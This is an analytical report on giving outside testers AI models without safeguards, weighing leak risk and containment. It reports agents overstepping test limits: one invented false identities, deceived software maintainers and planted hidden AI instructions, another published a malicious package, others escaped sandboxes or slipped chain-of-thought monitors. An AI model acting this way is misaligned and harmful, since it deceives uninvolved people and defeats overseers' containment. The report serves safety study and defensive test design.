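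The value of turning off classifiers depends on how many refusals come from the classifiers rather than the model. The biology software company LatchBio breaks down GPT-5.5's refusals in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. In one set-up, where the model only had to judge whether biology tasks were acceptable, 60% of the tasks LatchBio called routine ended in a refusal, and the classifiers were responsible for two thirds of those. Without them, the share refused could have fallen to 20% if the model had accepted everything they blocked. By contrast, nearly all refusals by xAI's Grok 4.6 come from the model itself, according to LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, so a tester who received Grok with its classifiers off would gain very little.

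For GPT-5.5, turning off the filter was enough for SecureBio's question-and-answer tests but not for the protein-design tasks or the expert conversations, where the model still held back. The need for a helpful-only model therefore looks strongest in open-ended and agentic biology, and much weaker for general knowledge, ordinary software work and most hacking tests.

### An experiment that would settle the question

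A developer and one trusted tester could directly measure the capability that safeguards hide. They would test a model's final snapshot in four conditions, with classifiers on or off and with refusals present or removed. They would remove the refusals in two different ways, to help reveal any damage caused by one of the methods. Every version would get the same harness and token budget, and the graders wouldn't know which version had written an answer.

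The testers would use two sets of open-ended tasks, one dangerous and one harmless but equally difficult. With the classifiers off throughout, let *P* be the score of the version that can still refuse and *H* the score of the helpful-only version. The capability hidden by refusal training is then roughly:

(*H* − *P* on dangerous tasks) − (*H* − *P* on harmless tasks)

The second bracket corrects for changes in general skill. In an invented example where the score on dangerous tasks rises from 20 to 60 and the score on harmless tasks falls from 85 to 80, the hidden capability would be 40 − (−5), or 45 points. The correction assumes that removing the refusals affects skill equally on both sets of tasks. The testers would calculate the result separately for biology, chemistry, hacking and general agent work.

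To learn whether testers need the helpful-only model, the developer would bring in a second team that never receives it. This team would spend several weeks testing the production model, first with its classifiers on and then with them off, and could use any of the substitutes. Before seeing the helpful-only model's results, the team would record its prediction of that model's score on each set of dangerous tasks. Only the first team would need access to the helpful-only model, which could stay on the developer's computers. The published results could leave out the questions and answers.

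If the second team's predictions were accurate to within a few points across several models of different sizes, testers could manage without helpful-only models, and the case for restricting those models would be much stronger. If the predictions were accurate on hacking but far too low on agentic biology, developers would have good reason to provide helpful-only models for biology and rely on classifier switches elsewhere.

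## How much harm a leaked or misused variant would add

Even if testers need a helpful-only model for some of their work, the developer still has to weigh what they would learn against the harm that could result if someone stole or misused the model. The relevant measure is marginal harm, meaning the harm an attacker could do with the model beyond what they could already do with other available tools. A stolen login adds almost no danger if the model hacks no better than one anybody can download, but it could matter a great deal if the model is far ahead of everything else.

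"Leak" can refer to very different events. A tester might misuse the model, or a thief might steal a tester's login or the model's weights. The model can also cause harm by its own actions during a test, but that is a containment problem.

### When a tester misuses the model

A malicious tester with a helpful-only model can ask for help with almost anything without first finding a jailbreak. In documented cases, testers' access has lasted from three working days to about three months. A tester keeps the model's answers even after the developer closes the account.

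How long those answers stay dangerous depends on the field. A method for breaking into a piece of software stops working once the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the update, but a workable method for making a pathogen doesn't go out of date like this.

The tester may also learn how to defeat the safeguards on the public version. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who can fine-tune a model and examine its classifiers discover ways around those classifiers, which could help attackers if they leaked. The developer can fix these weaknesses if it knows what the tester found, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent.

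A variant without safeguards often adds least to the harm a specialist could do in the field they test. A virologist already knows much of what a model could explain about viruses, but could gain far more from its help with hacking. This is another reason to remove only the safeguards that would interfere with a test.

### When someone steals a login

A thief with a tester's login gets the same answers as the tester, but nobody has vetted the thief. The thief can also share the login, and the access lasts until somebody notices the theft.

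Something close to this seems to have happened in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to a small group of companies to help them find flaws in their software. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord channel had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used the login of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, along with information from a data leak at Mercor, one of the firms through which Anthropic has recruited people for its uplift trials. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, the member whose login they used had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company.

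The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had found no breach beyond them. The evidence for the access is therefore fairly strong, although Anthropic did not confirm that it occurred.

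The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, so it probably did little damage. But its members had regular access for about two weeks, and Bloomberg's source said they could use other unreleased Anthropic models too. Anthropic said it was looking into "a report" of the access, which suggests it may have learned about the problem from journalists.

Once a developer knows about a theft, it can act quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US government order (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A developer can also cut off some users and not others. Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US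 order*).

Cancelling a stolen login doesn't help if the thief has already used the model's answers to train a copy. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's suggestion in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's ordinary models, using very large numbers of automated requests. A copy of a helpful-only model could be especially dangerous because its training data would include answers to dangerous questions. However, the developer would have a good chance of noticing so many requests.

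### When someone steals the weights

A thief with the weights can run the model privately for as long as they like, without classifiers, logs or a developer who can close the account. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers who publish a model's weights can no longer monitor its use everywhere, ban users or withdraw the model. A theft has much the same result, except that the thief may not share the weights. A state that wanted the model for its own hackers, for example, would have good reason to keep them secret.

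The best-known precedent is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta sent the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection. LLaMA was a base model, so it had no refusal training to remove. Meta could not recall the copies, but people had much less reason to want them after it published the weights of Llama 2, a better model, in July.

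If someone steals a model's weights, it makes little difference whether the model is helpful-only. A thief with the production model's weights can run it without the classifiers and then train the refusals away. In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based organisation, reported that people can strip the safety measures from leading models within three days, according to The National. A helpful-only copy might therefore save a capable thief a few days' work. Nearly all the extra harm comes from losing control of the weights, so it is very important that testers use the model on the developer's computers.

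The thief also needs the hardware to run the model. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Estimates of the hardware needed to run it range from eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips to 64 or more. The best closed models probably need similar hardware, though their developers don't publish the details. Few individuals could afford this, but a state or a large criminal group could.

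A thief can keep stolen model weights indefinitely, but the marginal harm from the theft shrinks over time. Once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, everyone has access to the same capabilities.

### What attackers already have

Attackers who can't get a helpful-only model can try to get past the safeguards on a public one. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the best protected systems now take experts much longer to break. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's public coding tool, to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations. A public model is still less dependable for attackers than a helpful-only one, because it may refuse at any point and the developer can ban the user.

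Attackers can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model themselves. Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models using 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. Of these models, 81 gave a complete answer, 51 gave useful advice, and only two provisionally passed. All 13 models it tested with their refusals removed failed.

Attackers evidently have many models to choose from, but it is less clear how much the models' answers would help them. People who openly said they were terrorists got a usable response in just under 2% of cases, so the models usually refused the most blatant requests. The National does not mention any comparison with what the same person could find online. Someone with useful advice would also still have much to do before they had a working weapon, as the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial found with far less dangerous material.

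How much a stolen closed model would add depends partly on how far behind open models are. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, UK AISI compared models on hacking alone, giving them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it was nearly seven months behind. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's October figures for hacking are less favourable to open models.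 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
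| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so these figures don't show that open models fell further behind on hacking between July and October. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

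Open models are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a cheaper, weaker model can therefore afford many more attempts, though more attempts won't help if the model can't do the task.

Open-weight models can already do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The fixes gave it clues about where to look, so the test is weaker evidence of its ability to find flaws that nobody knows about. Even so, an attacker doesn't need a stolen model to exploit the delay between publishing a fix and sending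 it to users.

### Where closed models are far ahead

A lag of four to seven months can mean a large difference in ability when progress comes in jumps, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports UK AISI's results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. GLM-5.2, which came out two months after Mythos Preview, typically stalled around step 11. Mythos Preview also took over a simulated industrial control system, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts.

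UK AISI warns that its lag figures don't predict whether open models will match these jumps as quickly as they matched earlier progress. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the two institutes' joint tests but was still far behind the leading American models. The lead could grow again, since Claude Fable 5.2 has set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted.

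The developers think their strongest models could add a great deal of harm without safeguards. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so a thief would gain access to that help by stealing a version without safeguards.

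The better a developer's safeguards are, the more harm a leaked copy without them adds, because attackers can do less with the public version. A stolen login to the version without safeguards saves a thief some effort if the public model is easy to jailbreak, but it could be the only practical way to get the answers that safeguards block if the public model is very hard to jailbreak.

The tests of simulated networks probably overstate the harm, because no defenders were trying to stop the attack. Real defenders also improve over time. Organisations can use the best closed models to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar tools, and UK AISI calls this lag "preparation time". If someone stole the weights of one of those models, defenders would lose some of that time.

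Defenders may already be overstretched. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, Nathan Lambert (2026) asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* whether he had underestimated the danger from open models. He describes the disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also points to reports that the people who respond to security emergencies are under strain, which he takes as a sign that the system is working. People usually disclose flaws to get them fixed, so the wave doesn't show how much harm attackers have done with AI.

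### An example with invented numbers

A developer can compare the benefits of giving testers access with the risks. On a simple view, access is worth it if

*q* · *r* · *L* > *p* · (*D* − *A*)

where

- *q* is the chance that the variant reveals a danger other tests would miss
- *r* is the chance that this discovery changes a decision, for example by delaying the release or leading to better safeguards
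- *L* is the loss that the changed decision avoids
- *p* is the chance that giving testers access leads to a leak or misuse
- *D* is the harm an attacker could do with the variant
- *A* is the harm the same attacker could do without it

The left side is the expected benefit, and *D* − *A* is the marginal harm.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the variant reveals a hidden danger, and a 50% chance that the discovery then changes a decision and avoids a loss of 100 units. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100, or 2.5 units. If a leak would add 40 units of harm, access is worth it if the chance of a leak is below 2.5 ÷ 40, or 6.25%. If a thief could steal the weights and do 400 units of extra harm, the chance of theft would have to be below 0.625%.

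A figure like 40 or 400 might come, for example, from how long open-weight models take to catch up with the variant. Suppose an attacker with the variant can do 80 extra units of harm a month until then. A thief whose stolen login works for half a month does 40 extra units, while one who has the weights can continue until an open-weight model catches up.

| What the thief has | How long it gives an advantage | Extra harm | Break-even chance of a leak |
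|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen login | Half a month | 40 | 6.25% |
| Stolen weights | 4 months | 320 | 0.78% |
| Stolen weights | 5 months | 400 | 0.625% |
| Stolen weights | 7 months | 560 | 0.45% |

The real pattern would be messier. Attackers can do a lot of damage in the first few days, before anyone knows what to look for. The lag figures also count from a model's release date, so someone who steals it during testing gets a few extra weeks. And if someone uses the model to make a pathogen, the harm doesn't stop when an open-weight model catches up.

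A developer would also have to add up the expected harm from each kind of leak. If giving testers access creates a 2% chance of 40 units of harm from a stolen login and a 0.1% chance of 400 units from stolen weights, the expected harm is 0.8 + 0.4, or 1.2 units. This is less than the expected benefit of 2.5 units, so access is worth it. If the developer sends the weights to the testers and the chance that they are stolen rises to 1%, the expected harm becomes 0.8 + 4, or 4.8 units, and access is no longer worth it.

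Only the risk that comes from giving testers access belongs in *p*. The risk that a hostile state steals the weights from the developer doesn't count, because it exists whether or not testers have access.

### Which numbers anyone can estimate

It is easiest to measure what attackers can do without the variant, because anyone can download the best open-weight models, remove their refusals and test them. It is harder to work out how much harm a given level of skill would cause. The figures are better for hacking than for biology. UK AISI warns that its lag figures apply only to hacking, and Epoch AI's general index doesn't measure how much a model would help someone make a pathogen.

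To estimate *D*, somebody has to test the model without its safeguards. The developer can run the first tests itself, but if it misses a dangerous capability, it will underestimate both the benefit of outside testing and the harm from a leak.

These two mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose the model in the example is ten times as dangerous as the developer thought. A stolen login might then add 400 units of harm instead of 40, but discovering the danger might avoid a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100. The break-even chance of a leak would still be 6.25%. A developer may therefore find it easier to estimate the ratio of *L* to *D* − *A* than either number alone. It would compare the harm from one thief having a dangerous model without safeguards to the harm from releasing that model to millions of people with weak safeguards.

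There is little public evidence about *q*. The experiment with two teams of testers described earlier would help by showing how often the team without the helpful-only model missed something important. *q* looks higher for open-ended and agentic biology than for hacking, since refusals seem to hide less in most hacking tests. The best closed models also have a clear lead in hacking that a thief could exploit. The case for sharing a fully helpful-only model is therefore weaker in hacking than in biology, especially if testers can do the job with only the classifiers off.

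The value of *r* depends on the developer. It is probably high for flaws in safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly fixed those that government testers found. It is harder to know how often a capability test changes a release. OpenAI considered the biology experts' scores for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and released both. Strict limits on publication could lower *r* by making a warning easier to ignore. If a developer would release a model whatever the testers found, *r* would be close to zero and access would not be worth even a small risk.

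The chance of a leak is the number we could learn most about from past experience, because developers have been sharing these models for years.

### What past leaks reveal about the risk

There appears to be no public record of an external tester leaking a helpful-only model. The two closest cases are LLaMA and Mythos Preview. LLaMA leaked after Meta gave it to outside researchers, but it was a base model. Someone with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models reportedly gave others access to Mythos Preview, but none of the press accounts describes that model as helpful-only.

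The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that testers are safe. Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive system for reporting incidents in which people misuse or exploit AI models, and note that developers and testers disclose little. Misuse by a single tester would be especially easy to miss.

Even a perfect record would leave a lot of uncertainty. If *n* tests have taken place without a leak, the highest chance of a leak per test that fits this record with 95% confidence is the value of *p* that solves

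(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of 40 tests led to a leak, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a leak per test is about 7.2%. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, and UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems by late 2025. If we assume that all 70 involved models without safeguards, that none leaked and that the public would have heard about any leak, the upper limit is about 4.2%. These assumptions are generous, since NIST doesn't say how many of CAISI's evaluations used such models.

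In the invented example, an upper limit of 4.2% on the chance of a leak would be low enough to justify access if the worst outcome were a stolen login, but far too high if testers held the weights. To show that the chance was below 0.625%, the institutes would need about 480 tests without a leak. CAISI took almost two years to complete its first 40 tests, so at that rate 480 would take it about two decades.

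## Whether testers can contain an agent that runs without safeguards

A test can cause harm even if nobody steals the model and every tester is honest. An agent runs commands and uses software, so if its test environment has a way out, it can attack systems unrelated to the test. This happened several times in 2026. OpenAI now plans for severe harm from hacking both by people who misuse its models and by models that act without authorisation, and it tries to guard against both while a model is still in development.

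The UK AISI incident in July is the most useful case to study because the institute published a detailed account of what its agents did and its own mistakes.

### What happened between 25 and 28 July

UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent practises hacking by itself over many steps. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of information that proves they succeeded.

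The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems, but the institute connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
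| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%. The institute published the totals and Sol's figures, so the Mythos 5 rate is calculated by subtraction. Both rates are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

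That agent searched GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, for words related to its task. It found a real project and seems to have mistaken it for part of the exercise, according to a diagram from the institute's technical report reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). The agent tried to get malicious code into the project. It invented people to vouch for the code, sent deceptive messages and files to the project's maintainers, and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools.

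An outsider, whom SC Media identifies as Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent denied it and used a second false identity to support the denial. It planned to post the two comments a few minutes apart so that they would look independent.

The maintainer refused the code. Someone suspicious of the code had also opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful and not because of a technical barrier.

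Sol's actions were less dramatic. It reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside internet services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but the set-up didn't work.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day the institute cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

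The response was fast, but the activity had started on 25 July. The alert went off because the agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Otherwise, the institute might have taken longer to notice, since it had no monitor on the test itself.

### The causes UK AISI names

The institute says the agents were trying to complete their task and kept looking for ways to do it after the obvious ones failed. In a number of runs, an error in the institute's instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The error can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

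The institute had also given the agents little guidance about the internet. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain what the agents could do online. UK AISI had not thought it clearly necessary to forbid attacks on outsiders when testing models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends.

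Open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, but UK AISI admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as the models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in the tests most likely to produce an attack.

There had been some warning signs. A week earlier, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In April, an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. Both findings showed that agents explore more than their testers intend, though neither predicted that an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger.

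Willison calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. He is probably right that someone should have expected agents to interact with real systems. It was harder to foresee how persistent the deception would be, and UK AISI says it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in its tests.

### Why this is not evidence about helpful-only models

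Willison also writes that the models had their "safety filters turned off". This is accurate, but readers could take it to mean that the models had no safety training. The institute turned off the classifiers, but its remark about alignment training makes sense only if the models had received that training.

The incident shows that a model's safety training may not keep it within the limits of a test. It can't show how a helpful-only agent behaves, but a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 might have behaved the same way, or worse.

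Whether testers can contain such an agent may depend on which parts of its training the developer removes. Refusal training doesn't necessarily teach a model to give up when a permitted task turns out to be impossible. Anthropic has separate training tasks for that, in which a legitimate obstacle blocks the model and it is rewarded only for accepting failure.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of these tasks and one without. It released the version without them, partly because its employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed the model's training from a midway point with a wider range of such tasks. It then scored the models' tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, from 1 (best) to 10. The new version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released one.

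A developer that builds a helpful-only model could keep this kind of training while leaving out refusals, so testers have good reason to ask whether it did. Changes in training can make an agent more dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simulation of an attack on another company. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the production models tested did. That variant was not helpful-only either, so the comparison shows only that training matters.

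A developer could find out whether a helpful-only agent needs stricter containment by running the same sealed exercise with two versions of one model snapshot, one helpful-only and the other with its classifiers off but its training intact. If both left the permitted scope equally often, testers could use the same containment for both. If the helpful-only agent did so far more often, it would need stricter limits, even in tests that had been safe with the other version.

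UK AISI says that the models are not commercially available as it configured them, but Anthropic says that partners with access to Mythos 5 also use it without cyber safeguards. Anthropic is writing security practices for these partners. They aren't running hacking exercises thousands of times, but their agent lacks some of the same safeguards.

### What the missing classifiers contributed

Anthropic later checked whether its classifiers would have stopped three similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations during tests. It replayed the records through the cyber classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. All three classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, during the instructions, probably because they described an offensive hacking exercise.

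The classifiers would have prevented the harm, but only by stopping the test. Even when Anthropic gave them only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, including many from before the model had reached the internet. They flag hacking whether or not the target is real, so a tester can't leave them on and still measure hacking skill.

Anthropic did not replay the UK AISI incident, and its results don't show how OpenAI's classifiers would perform. But the institute's instructions also described a hacking exercise, so Anthropic's classifiers would probably have blocked that exercise too. The institute had to run the agent without classifiers, so it needed other controls.

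| Control | Likely effect on the July incident | Cost to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have stopped the attack | Would have stopped the exercise |
| No internet access | Would have kept the agent away from real people | Less realistic, and testers have to supply the tools |
| Download-only access to approved sites | Would have blocked posts, messages and new accounts | Time to set up, and some tools won't work |
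| A task with a confirmed solution | Would have removed one reason to look elsewhere | Time to check it |
| A clear instruction to leave outsiders alone | Uncertain | Almost none |
| A live monitor that ends the run | Could have stopped the attack much earlier | False alarms may end valid runs |

Open internet access looks like the most important cause that the institute could have changed. Without it, a badly written task would have produced only a strange transcript. Better instructions alone would have been a weaker defence, because some agents left the permitted scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task.

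Anthropic's experiments suggest that the value of clear instructions depends on the model. Anthropic restarted models from points in its own incidents after changing the information they saw. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed with an attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 continued after Anthropic added evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

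### Other tests that reached real systems

The UK AISI agents reached the internet because the institute let them. In the other incidents reported that summer, the developer or tester had intended to keep the agents offline.

| Models | Who ran the test | How they reached the internet | What they broke into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models, in four incidents | Anthropic, in environments run by Irregular | Configuration errors | Systems belonging to several outside organisations |
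| An OpenAI model | Irregular | Configuration error | A real website |
| Several OpenAI models | OpenAI | A previously unknown flaw in the sandbox | Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data |

Anthropic disclosed three of the four Claude incidents on 30 July. In August it found the fourth, which happened in January, and it says the same partner had built that test. In all four, the models lacked cyber classifiers, and Anthropic stated in its instructions that they had no internet access.

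In the most serious of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. The model used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. UK AISI found that no attempt of this kind succeeded in its own incident.

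OpenAI's incident with Irregular was simpler. The name of the exercise's fictional target turned out to be a real web address, and the model exploited a basic weakness in that site. OpenAI says the test used reduced safeguards but does not specify which ones were reduced. It also says Irregular has reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment.

Of these cases, only the Hugging Face attack in July involved agents breaking out of a sandbox, and OpenAI was running that test itself. In an early summary, Willison (2026) wrote that the agents' aim was to get the solutions to the hacking test. METR, which investigated later, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

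Developers as well as outside testers have failed to contain agents. Faulty configuration at Irregular caused several incidents, but the only confirmed escape happened in a test that a developer ran itself. Using an outside tester adds the risk that the developer and the tester each assume the other has checked the environment. Anthropic had access to the records of its tests with Irregular and still took months to find the break-ins.

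UK AISI noticed its incident within about three days. Anthropic found its April incident after about three months and its January incident after about seven. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The review that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure missed the January incident. The company later scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

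### Closing the network and checking the task

After the incident, UK AISI began building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges. Internet access used to be the default in these exercises, but staff now have to justify it for each test. The institute is also adding checks that a task is correctly described and that an agent can solve it as intended. It wants testers to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its remit, and to limit the consequences in advance.

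Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow similar security practices. By default, the environment can connect only to the model. The tester must confirm this before every evaluation and keep the login keys for the model outside the environment. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they could reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeds its limits.

Before they begin, testers should also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic suggests doing this inside a second sandbox. Such a test could have exposed a flaw like the one in the Hugging Face attack, which nobody would have found by checking that the settings were correct. But a model that fails to escape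 in a few hours may succeed in one of several thousand later runs.

Anthropic also wants limits written as instructions rather than descriptions. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" but somebody has misconfigured the network, it may find a working connection and conclude that the internet it sees is part of the exercise. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply. One of Anthropic's research models spent a long time testing whether its connection was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it usually continued the attack.

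Giving an agent a way to stop would also help. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that its target was no longer accessible and tried to abandon the task, but it could not end the run. It tried to abort seven more times, and broke into outside systems along the way. Adding a button that ends the task and alerts a tester would have taken almost no effort.

The hardest practical problem is supplying tools to an agent that has no internet access. A tester can install some in advance or keep a local store of software the agent can download from, but the agent could then attack that store. In Anthropic's simplified re-creation of the Hugging Face incident, the only way out was through an internal package manager, a service that supplies software, to a machine with an internet connection. The safest setup would have no such connection during a test, even if the agent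 then lacked some tools that a real attacker could use.

These precautions matter most for agents that can run commands or send messages. If a biologist asks a helpful-only chatbot questions, the model has no direct way to attack anybody, and the main dangers are still misuse and leaks. Web search adds some risk, particularly if the tool lets the model fill in forms or upload files. For the protein-design tests where helpful-only access seems especially valuable, the tester can often install the biology software on an isolated machine. Biology tests don't usually require the agent to attack computers, so its cyber classifiers could stay on.

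Agents can try to get past their restrictions outside hacking tests too. Anthropic gave its models ordinary kinds of software and data tasks that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The instructions included no hacking exercise. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Watching the agent while it works

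The Claude runs that broke into real systems lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Nobody can read thousands of records that long in real time, so testers need software that monitors each run and can stop it or alert a person.

A useful monitor has to distinguish actions the test permits from those it doesn't. A cyber classifier that blocks all hacking is too strict, while a general security system may detect only unusual traffic, as was the case at UK AISI. Anthropic therefore asks testers to give the monitor the limits of each exercise and access to the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the agent exceeds those limits, the monitor should end the run and alert someone. UK AISI is introducing live monitoring that can flag or block such actions.

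The monitor needs to end the run because an agent may look for a way around a single blocked action. Anthropic replayed its incidents through a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by Claude Code but lets the agent continue. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic let the model continue after a block, the model often tried something similar, which the classifier also blocked. Anthropic thinks the classifier would probably have stopped Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. The classifier would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked so much like the permitted exercise.

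Reading the model's reasoning can help a monitor or mislead it. Anthropic tested another system, which reviews records afterwards, on the same incidents. It flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the model kept stating that everything was simulated. In the research model's case, the reasoning helped, and the system would have caught the incident only because the model described the harm it had done. A tester could run checks both with and without the reasoning and stop the agent if either one raised an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

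Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents. This is a fairly easy test, because Anthropic built the monitors after studying that behaviour. They might miss a different kind of attack.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors, though mostly in tests where they were instructed to try. OpenAI has found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. Network limits are a better first defence than a monitor because they don't depend on what a model writes about its intentions.

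Live monitoring also eases the conflict over secret questions. A government institute can run the monitor on its own machines and tell the developer only that a test exceeded its limits. This keeps the institute's tasks secret, but the developer has to trust its monitoring. The institute also has to keep a full record, because both will need it to find out whom the agent contacted if an attack reaches outsiders.

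### Testing Astra in a simulation

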